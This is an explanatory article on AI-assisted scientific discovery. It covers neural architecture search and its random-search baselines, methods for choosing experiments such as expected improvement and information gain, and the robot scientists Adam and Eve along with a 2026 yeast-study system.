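# AI-assisted scientific discovery beyond neural architecture search: how it works and how to forecast it

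## What architecture search is, and what other machine-assisted discovery looks like

AI-assisted scientific discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to do parts of scientific research, such as proposing explanations, choosing and running experiments, predicting results and interpreting data. Computer scientists have written programs for this kind of work since the 1960s, beginning in chemistry, and researchers now use them in biology, medicine, materials science and mathematics. For a long time, the standard example of AI applied to AI research itself was neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program searches for better neural network designs. NAS is a useful starting point because its designers must specify in code which candidates the program may consider and what counts as a good one. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease can rarely specify either completely.

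### How architecture search works

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights but not the architecture, which is the number of layers, the operation each performs and which layers feed which others. For most of the field's history, people chose the architecture by trial and error. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the automated search for architectures into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

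The search space is the set of candidates the system can consider. A small space makes the search easier, but it builds in the designers' assumptions and may exclude designs nobody has thought of. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate. It can be as simple as random sampling, or it can imitate evolution by mutating the candidates that have done well so far. The evaluator is whatever the system uses to judge how good a candidate is. In NAS, this step is called performance estimation, and it usually means training the network and then testing it on data it has not seen. In other fields, the evaluator may be a proof checker, a simulation or a laboratory measurement.

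NAS became a mainstream research topic after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each layer of its networks applied filters, small grids of weights that slide across an image and respond to local patterns. For each layer, the system chose a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same four values, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That makes 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible fifteen-layer networks, before counting the optional connections that let a layer take input from any earlier one.

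In each cycle of the search, a second neural network, the controller, generates the description of a candidate network one choice at a time, drawing each choice from a probability distribution that depends on earlier choices. Software then builds the candidate and trains it on 45,000 images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, checking its accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward, R, is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing stretches differences near the top of the scale, so a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% increases the reward from 0.729 to 0.779.

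The last step of the cycle changes the controller's own weights, θ, so as to raise the reward it can expect, J(θ). Calculus gives no direct answer here, because accuracy is not a smooth function of choices such as "filter height 3". Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule that estimates the right direction of change from a sample of m candidates:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

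Here aₜ is the t-th choice in a candidate's description, Rₖ is the reward of the k-th candidate and b is a running average of earlier rewards. When a candidate's reward is above this average, the term in brackets is positive and the update makes every choice in its description more likely. When the reward is below the average, the update makes those choices less likely. The controller then draws new candidates from the updated distribution.

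Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each with eight candidates in training, so that 800 networks trained at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The search went through 12,800 networks. It took 28 days, according to Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, which comes to 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single chip. (They print the total as GPU-hours, but 800 chips for 28 days gives GPU-days, the unit in *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020).)

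The best network from the search misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best human design in their comparison, a version of a network called DenseNet, had an error of 3.46%. The system came close to the best human design, but with considerable human help. Zoph and Le also fixed the depths at which the network could shrink the image, grouped its layers into blocks of three, and tuned the best network's training settings afterwards.

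Zoph and Le found that the learning controller clearly beat random search on a separate language task, but the gap shrank once the search space improved. In 2017, Zoph and colleagues searched only for a small building block, which they stacked many times to make a full network. The search took four days on 500 faster GPUs, and they estimated that it was roughly seven times as efficient. In the new space, random search did only slightly worse than the controller, so much of the credit for such results belongs to the people who designed the space. Elsken and colleagues describe a later comparison on CIFAR-10 in which random search reached about 4% error, against about 3.5% for both evolution and a learned controller.

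Language models have since begun to take over that part of the work too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had language models write new architectures directly as code instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. They looked for designs within a family that processes long texts with less computation than the usual architectures. After 1,773 experiments, their best design beat the baseline by an average of 0.97 points across a set of benchmarks, while the strongest human-designed competitor beat it by 0.34. The evaluator also changed, since a third of each candidate's score came from a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

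In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model drafted one good network and divided it into slots with several alternatives each, and a conventional algorithm searched the combinations. The result beat published methods on 11 of 17 tasks. Working alone, the language model improved its designs quickly and then stalled, but the conventional search still found gains on most of the tasks after that point.

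### Why forecasters took it as the standard case

People who forecast AI progress are particularly interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that weak forms of this loop are already at work, and they list NAS as their first concrete example. The 39 cases that Woodside (2023) collected for the Center for AI Safety in *Examples of AI Improving AI* also include NAS, with the language model GPT-4 doing the searching. In 2018, OpenAI had already mentioned architecture search in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the computing that goes into AI systems, as a way for developers to use more chips in parallel.

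NAS is attractive because a run continues without people once they have set it up. It produces an error rate on a public benchmark, which anyone can compare with that of a human design, and the compute it uses is measured in GPU-days. The product is also AI technology, so an improvement can feed back into AI research.

NAS improved AI less directly than the phrase "AI improving AI" suggests. Zoph and Le's CIFAR-10 search produced image classifiers, which cannot design neural networks, so the gain could reach later AI systems only if engineers adopted the designs. NAS also had the advantage of a large set of photographs that people had already labelled, which made scoring automatic. Genewein and colleagues consider the supply of good feedback one of the likelier practical barriers to self-improvement, because a self-improvement loop may stall or degenerate when evaluation cannot keep up.

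### Earlier discovery programs

Elsewhere in science, discovery programs long predate Zoph and Le's work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. The program searched through possible structures, guided by chemists' written-down knowledge. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for reading the spectra from examples. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon described in 1987, looked for laws in tables of numbers by trying out ratios and products of the measured quantities until one stayed constant. For the planets' distances from the sun (D) and orbital periods (P), for instance, D³/P² is constant, which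 is Kepler's third law. Scientists already knew the laws BACON found, but King values it for showing that a machine could carry out part of the reasoning as a series of explicit steps.

In 1986 Don Swanson took a different approach and drew a new hypothesis from published papers. One body of medical literature covered fish oil's effect on blood viscosity, and another covered blood viscosity in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Swanson combined the two and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, a link that no publication had made directly. This suggested that other unnoticed hypotheses were spread across papers that no one person would read together. All of this work relied on existing data or papers. In 1990 Żytkow and colleagues built what King counts as the first AI system to control laboratory equipment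 directly. From then on, a program could collect the observations it needed to decide between rival explanations.

### Hypotheses, experiments and predictions

The word "discovery" often covers several different tasks, which Swanson's case helps separate. A hypothesis is a claim about the world that an experiment could show to be false, such as "fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome." To propose it, a person or machine has to pick it out from all the other pairings of substances and diseases. Choosing an experiment means deciding which measurement to make next, perhaps a trial in patients or a cheaper test of blood viscosity first. Predicting a result means estimating the outcome of a measurement before anyone makes it, such as how far a given dose will thin the blood.

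A program may do one of these tasks well and the others not at all. A perfect model of blood viscosity would never identify Raynaud's syndrome as a topic to study unless somebody asked it to. Swanson's method identified it but did not establish whether there was an effect or how large it would be. In NAS the tasks almost merge, because proposing an architecture also determines the obvious experiment, which is to train it. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a proof settles a claim without an experiment.

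### Four kinds of system

King sorts current systems into four overlapping classes, of which predictive models are the most familiar. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. With such models, people frame the question, select the training data, and decide what to do with the prediction.

Language-model agents are language models that use tools, such as literature search and code execution, over many steps towards a goal. In Co-Scientist, several agents generate, debate and rank hypotheses in biomedicine. Such systems can propose hypotheses and experiments in almost any field with a written literature. They can also invent references or offer plausible ideas with no experimental support, and most leave physical experiments to people or separate equipment.

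In a self-driving laboratory, software selects an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software analyses the result to select the next one, all within a domain that people have defined. The robot Eve did this in early-stage drug discovery, screening compounds and using the results to choose which to test next. Zoph and Le's controller followed much the same loop, but its experiments ran on graphics processors instead of in a laboratory. A self-driving laboratory doesn't have to state a hypothesis. For example, it can find the best temperature for a reaction without explaining why that temperature is best.

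King reserves the name "AI scientist" for a system that does explain. It has to form hypotheses from background knowledge, work out what each implies, choose experiments that would distinguish between them, have those experiments run and revise its beliefs afterwards. This definition is demanding, and it excludes a program that only writes up research papers. King's model for the class is Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes. The survey treats Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. King worked on both, so this history is partly an account of King's own work.

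These classes describe what a system does. King uses a separate scale for how much it does without people, from 0 (an ordinary computational tool) to 5 (a system that finds important problems and pursues them unaided). Level 3 systems run the whole experimental loop on a question people have set. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) similarly charts the stages of research against degrees of autonomy. A system's level is a poor guide to the quality of its science because, as King points out, a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

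## The theory of choosing experiments, and where architecture search differs

A system that runs its own experiments needs a rule for picking the next one, and the right rule depends on what the experiments are for. A chemist may want to find the candidate reaction with the highest yield, while a biologist may want to test competing explanations, such as which of four genes causes a defect. Both can use active learning, which means choosing each measurement based on what the results so far leave uncertain, whether that is which candidate is best or which explanation is correct.

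### Searching for the best candidate

Suppose a robot can run a reaction at any temperature between 20 °C and 120 °C, and each run takes several hours. Bayesian optimisation is a form of active learning that looks for the best temperature in few runs. After some initial runs, the software fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that stands in for the reaction. For any temperature x, the surrogate gives a predicted yield, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x), which describes how far the true yield may lie from the prediction. A common surrogate, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, so σ(x) is small near temperatures the robot has tried and larger far from them.

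An acquisition rule combines the two numbers into one score per candidate, and the robot tests the candidate with the highest score. One widely used rule is expected improvement. If f* is the best yield so far, a new run with yield f(x) improves on it by f(x) − f*, or by zero if the new yield is lower. When the surrogate's prediction has a normal distribution, the average improvement is

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f*) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

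Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term favours candidates with a high predicted yield, and the second favours uncertain ones.

For example, suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The surrogate predicts 72% at 90 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 68% at 50 °C, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The expected improvement is 2.01 points at 90 °C and 2.29 points at 50 °C, so the robot tries 50 °C. The predicted yield there is below the current best, but there is a fair chance of a much better result. If the standard deviation at 50 °C were only 5 points, the expected improvement there would fall to 1.15 points and the robot would choose 90 °C.

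After each run, the software refits the surrogate and calculates new scores. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a design for a materials-discovery platform, limits the choice to candidates that meet access and safety restrictions, and lets a human reviewer override the rule's recommendation. Choosing experiments this way depends heavily on realistic standard deviations. If they are too small, the robot keeps testing close to its current best and may never visit a better region.

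### Choosing between explanations

The biologist needs a different score, because the best experiment may be one whose result has no value in itself. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, supplied one for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach a decision. Lindley's measure builds on Claude Shannon's information theory, which expresses uncertainty as entropy. If hypothesis i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

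H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

Suppose exactly one of four genes, A, B, C and D, causes the defect, and all four are equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions would identify the gene. An error-free test shows whether the gene is one of A and B or one of C and D. Either result leaves two equally likely genes, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the test yields 1 bit of information.

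Another test checks gene A alone. With probability 1/4 the result is positive and no uncertainty remains. With probability 3/4 it is negative and three genes remain, leaving log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The average entropy after the test is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the test yields 0.81 bits of information.

Now suppose the first test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the result points to A and B, they each have a probability of 45%, and C and D each have 5%. The remaining entropy is 1.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits, so the 10% error rate removes almost half of the information.

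Prices can change the choice. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians usually formulate the choice as maximising information with experimental costs set aside. With some invented prices, the ranking of the three tests reverses:

| Test | Expected gain (bits) | Price | Bits per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C and D, no errors | 1.00 | $1,000 | 1.00 |
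| A alone, no errors | 0.81 | $500 | 1.62 |
| A and B against C and D, 10% errors | 0.53 | $300 | 1.77 |

The noisy test now gives the most bits per dollar, but that measure is only a rough guide. Running the noisy test three times and taking the majority result costs $900 and still gives the wrong answer 2.8% of the time, even if the errors are independent. A laboratory that needs near-certainty might as well pay $1,000 for the accurate test. If every test takes a month and the laboratory can run only one at a time, the accurate test is the better choice at almost any price.

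The choice of experiment also depends on which uncertainty the software is meant to reduce. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, distinguish information about an unknown quantity in a model from information about future observations. The two can favour different experiments, because rival explanations may make almost the same predictions over most of the range. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system where language models propose several hypotheses and the software picks experiments that would tell them apart. The system recovered the true mechanism more often, and with fewer queries, than earlier methods on three benchmarks, two of which its developers had built.

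Choosing experiments in this way considers only the hypotheses on the list, so it can miss an effect that none of them predicts. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to discover an unknown equation over 12 rounds, with two new measurements in each. As one variable increased, the output fell smoothly except for a narrow peak covering 7% of the variable's range. The starting data missed the peak, so the models proposed smooth curves, which agreed where the peak lay and differed slightly elsewhere.

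In 32 trials, Sonnet 5.5 measured inside the peak region 19 times and GPT-6.1-Sol only once. Random sampling would have reached it in 82% of trials. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreement between its curves more closely than Sonnet 5.5 did, but it solved none of the trials, while Sonnet 5.5 solved seven. A rule that always measured the middle of the widest gap reached the region every time, though it was given the variable to vary. Cang built the task around this trap, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real research. They do support making some early measurements in unexplored regions, even where all current hypotheses agree.

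*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) makes a related point about language-model planners, which propose more experiments than a laboratory can run. The hard part is picking the informative ones and recognising when all the models under consideration are wrong. In that case, the paper recommends that the system stop making claims and refer the problem to a person.

### Six differences between architecture search and laboratory science

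NAS is the same kind of problem as the chemist's, since its aim is to find a high-scoring candidate. Its conditions are also unusually favourable, in part because each evaluation is relatively fast and cheap. A laboratory running one test a day would need 35 years to test as many candidates as Zoph and Le's program did in four weeks. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) notes that robots have eased this bottleneck in chemistry and materials science. Candidate biological molecules are still slow and expensive to make and test for function.

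Noise affects both fields. Training the same architecture from different random starting weights gives different accuracies, and *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) found that this randomness significantly affected how architectures ranked. Running time is also a noisy score. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), programs slowed each other down when they were tested in parallel, so the researchers timed the finalists again before choosing between them. Repeating a run on a computer is usually easy, though, and researchers can store its random seed, whereas a biologist cannot restore a batch of cells to an earlier state.

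The search space in NAS is also given in advance, as it is when a laboratory looks for the best temperature. But when a biologist looks for the cause of a disease, the true cause may not be on any list of hypotheses, just as the peak was missing in Cang's trials.

In NAS, the score measures almost exactly what the researcher wants, such as a network's accuracy on new photographs when the goal is to classify photographs accurately. Laboratory scores are more often proxies. The aptamer study used short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target molecule. When the researchers tested candidates against several targets, selectivity fell sharply because some strands contained patterns that bound to many things. The language-model agents found the cause in the sequencing data and switched to other families of structures. A search that scored only binding to one target would have kept rewarding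 the unselective strands.

A failed candidate in NAS is usually less informative than a negative result in hypothesis testing, because a low score does not show which of the network's many design choices was at fault. In the gene example, a negative test of A rules A out and removes 0.42 bits of uncertainty, but only if the test worked. A real laboratory has to run control experiments to distinguish a true negative from one caused by a degraded reagent.

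Finally, a NAS program doesn't have to explain why a good network works, because an engineer can use the network without knowing. A biologist usually wants to know the mechanism, because it helps predict what will happen in another tissue or with another drug.

These differences depend more on the task than on the field. When a robot laboratory optimises a known recipe, people have already supplied the ingredients and the way to score results, and nobody requires an explanation. The task then resembles NAS more than testing hypotheses about genes, and the main remaining differences are the cost and noise of each run. King similarly distinguishes the robot Adam, which tested hypotheses, from Eve, which searched for good compounds. The methods overlap too. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats NAS as a special case of tuning a system's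 settings, for which Bayesian optimisation is a standard tool. It is therefore reasonable to apply lessons from NAS to self-driving laboratories that optimise, but much less so to systems meant to explain.

### How random search tested architecture search

The most useful of those lessons is that a fair test of a search strategy compares it with random choice, using the same search space and training procedure. By 2019, researchers had published many NAS methods, and most papers reported that the final network was better than earlier ones. This did not show how much the search strategy had contributed.

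Li and Talwalkar ran this test with about as much computing as DARTS, a leading method that adjusts architectures gradually using calculus. Their program picked architectures at random and stopped training the weak ones early. On CIFAR-10, its best network misclassified 2.85% of the test images, against a published 2.89% for another leading method, ENAS. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS; lower perplexity means the model predicts the next word better. DARTS still beat this baseline, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

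Li and Talwalkar then added weight sharing, in which all candidates use the same set of weights, so the program does not have to train each one from scratch. Random search with weight sharing gave the best NAS result then published on Penn Treebank and was comparable to DARTS on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 NAS papers from major conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

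*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared search methods with random sampling, a weaker baseline than random search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which evaluates many random architectures and keeps the best, from random sampling, which draws one and returns it. Yu and colleagues ran each method ten times and trained the resulting architectures in the same way. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures had an average perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO.

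On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.4% accuracy and the three methods between 96.6% and 96.9%. Yu and colleagues' own statistical tests put ENAS and NAO ahead of random sampling on CIFAR-10, so their conclusion that none of the methods significantly beat it is slightly too strong. But the advantage was less than half a percentage point and required a full search.

One reason is that the designers had already removed most bad architectures from the space. On average, the best of k random draws is in roughly the top 1/k of candidates. This is good enough when most candidates are similar, but not when a few are far better than the rest. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested random search on NASBench-101, a collection of about 423,000 small networks with known performance. Even after 2,000 draws, the chosen network averaged 93.66% accuracy, while the best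 available reached 94.18%, so a better strategy could still improve on random search.

Yu and colleagues found another reason in the evaluator. In search spaces small enough to train every architecture separately, they compared the true ranking with the ranking under weight sharing. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.004 for the text networks and 0.195 for the image networks. Weight sharing had cut a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one, but its scores were nearly useless for ranking. Without weight sharing, the search methods beat random sampling by a significant margin.

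The same problem has returned with language models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that repeatedly asks a language model to improve its earlier programs, with two simpler procedures on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first procedure, which asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs before each new batch, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

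Their result on the search space is more striking. On one problem, where lower values are better, every method improved the previous best from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Most of the improvement therefore came from this human change to the problem.

### Does ASI-Arch innovate or optimise?

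Xu and colleagues describe their system, ASI-Arch, as a shift from "automated optimization" to "automated innovation" because its language models can write designs that nobody listed in advance.

In each cycle, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four other good ones and relevant extracts from summaries of about 100 papers. It writes a new design as code and gives a reason for the change. Other software rejects designs that are too similar to earlier ones or contain errors. The system then trains a small version with 20 million weights, and a language model analyses the result for use in later cycles. The system trains promising designs again with 340 million weights, and the best five with 1.3 billion.

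People still set the boundaries of the search space, although it is larger than a menu of filter sizes. The instructions require the model to start from an existing design, DeltaNet, preserve its inputs, outputs and core dimensions, and avoid computations that grow with the square of the text's length. Xu and colleagues also chose the benchmarks and the scoring formula. The system is therefore doing optimisation in the ordinary sense, searching for designs that score highly on a measure people gave it.

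The system seems to reach its best designs by recombining known ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each part of the designs to its origin. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to published papers, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. Across all the designs, the original share was higher, at 10.1%. The best designs relied mainly on familiar components such as gates and convolutions. A language model's judgement of originality is rough evidence. Xu and colleagues reply that human researchers also do their best work this way, which is a reasonable defence of the system but weakens the contrast between "innovation" and optimisation.

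Some evidence supports the stronger claim. The system summarised its best designs as general rules and applied them to three other families of networks. The selected variants improved average accuracy by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points, so at least one set of rules was useful beyond DeltaNet. The gains over DeltaNet itself are less certain. The five finalists beat it by an average of 0.77 points on benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.29 on new ones. The results table gives one score per design and no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.29-point gain is noise.

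The small networks were also an imperfect guide to the larger ones. The design with the highest benchmark score at 20 million weights, 40.7, scored 43.4 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million weights scored 44.6, but only 37.0 at 20 million.

Testing the search itself would require comparing its designs with ones the same language model writes independently, under the same instructions and budget. Xu and colleagues instead compare ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for improving programs. Each system made 120 attempts, and 37.4% of ASI-Arch's produced a valid design, against 8.3% of OpenEvolve's, or about 45 valid designs against 10. The best of 45 designs will usually beat the best of 10 even if the two systems' designs are equally good on average. ASI-Arch is clearly better at writing architectures that work, but it is still uncertain whether its accumulated experience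 leads it to better ideas.

### Why the cost of checking matters

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the difference in progress between fields comes from how hard it is to check candidate solutions. In mathematics and program search, software can verify a candidate almost for free, so systems can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. This approach has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

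If a candidate costs g to generate and c to check, and a share p of candidates succeed, the average cost of a success is (g + c)/p. When generating a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs one cent, making generation ten times cheaper reduces the cost of a success by a factor of about nine, but if checking costs $1,000, the same change saves less than 0.1%. In the second case, AI helps mainly by raising p or making the tests cheaper.

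*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, offers some support. It found only nine systems that closed the whole loop from hypothesis to result and back. Seven used a program or another mechanical check to evaluate results, and one was only self-reported to have closed the loop. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials system that predates the use of language models, was externally validated by physical experiment. The count depends on the survey's sample and strict criteria, since King describes both Adam and Eve as running physical loops years earlier.

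Checks must be reliable as well as quick to run, so the relevant measure is the resources needed for a check that tracks the real goal. Weight sharing cut the compute needed for evaluations in NAS by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but the search methods then did little better than chance. *Autonomous Research Agents* raises a similar concern about systems in which one language model judges another's work, and gives more weight to claims that an independent check has confirmed.

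AI can also change that cost. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, partly because proof checkers such as Lean have made verification much cheaper, although generating proofs can still take a lot of expensive computing. In medicine, it suggests that software could shorten recruitment for clinical trials by matching patients to them. Researchers would still have to wait for the treatment to take effect.

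## Laboratory studies in which a machine chose the experiments

A good rule for choosing experiments should save time and money. Researchers can measure the saving by running two rules on the same problem and comparing how many experiments, or how much money, each needs to reach the same result. This is expensive with real experiments because the laboratory also has to pay for those chosen by the worse rule. Many studies instead report what the machine found, or simulate a search using existing data. The project that included King's first robot scientist, Adam, made the direct comparison.

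### Adam and the price of an experiment

Adam's builders explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that it looked for the genes in baker's yeast that encode "locally orphan" enzymes. An enzyme is a protein that drives a particular chemical reaction. It is locally orphan if biologists know that yeast contains it but not which genes encode it.

Adam's software held a logical model of yeast metabolism, a set of statements about which reactions turn one compound into another, which enzymes catalyze them and which genes encode those enzymes. To fill a gap in the model, it used databases of known genes and standard programs for finding similar sequences to form hypotheses, each linking an orphan enzyme to a yeast gene that might encode it.

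The robot tested hypotheses by growing yeast strains that each lacked one gene. If the missing gene encodes an enzyme needed to make the amino acid tryptophan, the strain will not grow on a basic medium, but it will grow if the robot adds tryptophan or a compound made after the blocked step. Each hypothesis therefore predicts which additions will restore growth, and each result counts against the hypotheses that predicted a different outcome.

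Some of these compounds are much more expensive than others. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the selection rule aimed to minimise the total cost of matching the enzymes to their genes. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, estimated that cost for each possible next test. In simplified form, the estimate is

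expected cost ≈ Cₜ + C̄ · [p · J₊ + (1 − p) · J₋]

Here Cₜ is the price of the test, C̄ is the average price of the other tests, and p is the probability that the strain grows. J₊ and J₋ are estimates of how many more tests the robot will need if the strain grows or does not grow, respectively. Each is roughly the entropy, in bits, of the remaining hypotheses.

In the earlier example of four candidate genes, a $1,000 test that splits the genes into two pairs leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and a $500 test of gene A alone leaves 1.19 bits on average. If later tests cost $600 each, the expected total is $1,600 starting with the even split and about $1,210 starting with gene A, so the rule selects gene A first. The even split would have the lower expected total only if later tests cost more than about $2,650 each.

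In the 2004 experiments, the system had to reconstruct parts of a pathway that biologists had already worked out, so that the researchers could score its conclusions. The rule cost about a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random and about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one. The factor of 100 overstates the rule's advantage, because a sensible biologist would not choose expensive chemicals as readily as cheap ones, as random selection does. The factor of three is more realistic. King and colleagues described the rule as competitive with human performance, so its main advantage was that it didn't need a person to choose the experiments.

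The cost comparison used earlier equipment because Adam only entered service at the end of 2005. Adam had three incubators, three robotic arms and a freezer, and could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

By 2009 Adam had moved on to genes whose functions nobody knew. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) reported in *The automation of science* that Adam had generated and tested hypotheses by itself, and that people had confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and found statistically significant support for 12 that had no previous evidence. The manual experiments included biochemical tests of three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme.

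These findings added to knowledge, but only a little for the money spent. King conceded in Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* that spending the same budget on human biologists would probably have been more cost-effective. The two-thirds saving was on experiments and did not include the cost of building the robot.

### Eve and the 2026 yeast system

A standard drug screen tests every compound in a library against a target, such as an enzyme that a parasite needs. King's second robot, Eve, instead fitted a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and tested the compounds the model selected.

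*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams et al., 2015) found that this selection was more economical than standard screening. The finding comes from an economic model, so it depends on the assumed prices and the assumed value of a successful compound. Eve's finds included TNP-470, an anti-cancer compound that strongly inhibits an enzyme of *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. The researchers validated the effect on the enzyme, but a treatment would require much more work.

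On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a successor that also studies yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that can identify promising biological questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the announcement, describes more precisely what the system did.

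It started with a database of roughly 60,000 facts about yeast. A logic program searched these for patterns, such as a group of strains that tolerate lithium poorly, and a statistical model linked the patterns to amino acid levels in an existing dataset. For example, if strains that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain little arginine, adding arginine might help yeast survive lithium. The search produced 1,933 hypotheses of this kind.

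Language models then turned selected hypotheses into experimental designs, and robots grew the yeast. Mass spectrometry showed whether the added compound had accumulated inside the cells. Each experiment also had a control with a different amino acid. If that amino acid had a similar effect, the result was not specific to the compound in the hypothesis.

The researchers report nine tested hypotheses:

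| Added compound | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
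| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

The arginine and caffeine result is the most convincing. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4% and arginine alone by 2.5% for each millimole per litre. Together they reduced it by 19.0% per millimole beyond their separate effects, and arginine accumulated in the cells as the hypothesis required. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine without accumulating, so a compound that the cells make from glutamate was probably responsible.

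The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own data. After glutamate unexpectedly helped yeast tolerate formic acid, a statistical analysis of the cells' chemistry identified other compounds that might matter. The system picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly rescued the yeast, but it and formic acid are each very toxic alone, and Brunnsåker and colleagues caution that saturation may have affected the result. For the last hypothesis in the table, the system found the answer in its records of an earlier control, so it did not need a new experiment.

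Six of the nine hypotheses concerned compounds that clearly changed resistance, and three of those six predicted the direction of the change correctly. Guessing would also get three right on average. Six cases are too few to show that the predictions are no better than guessing, and the system may still be good at finding pairs that interact in some way. To establish that, the laboratory would also have to test randomly chosen pairs, and Brunnsåker and colleagues report no such comparison.

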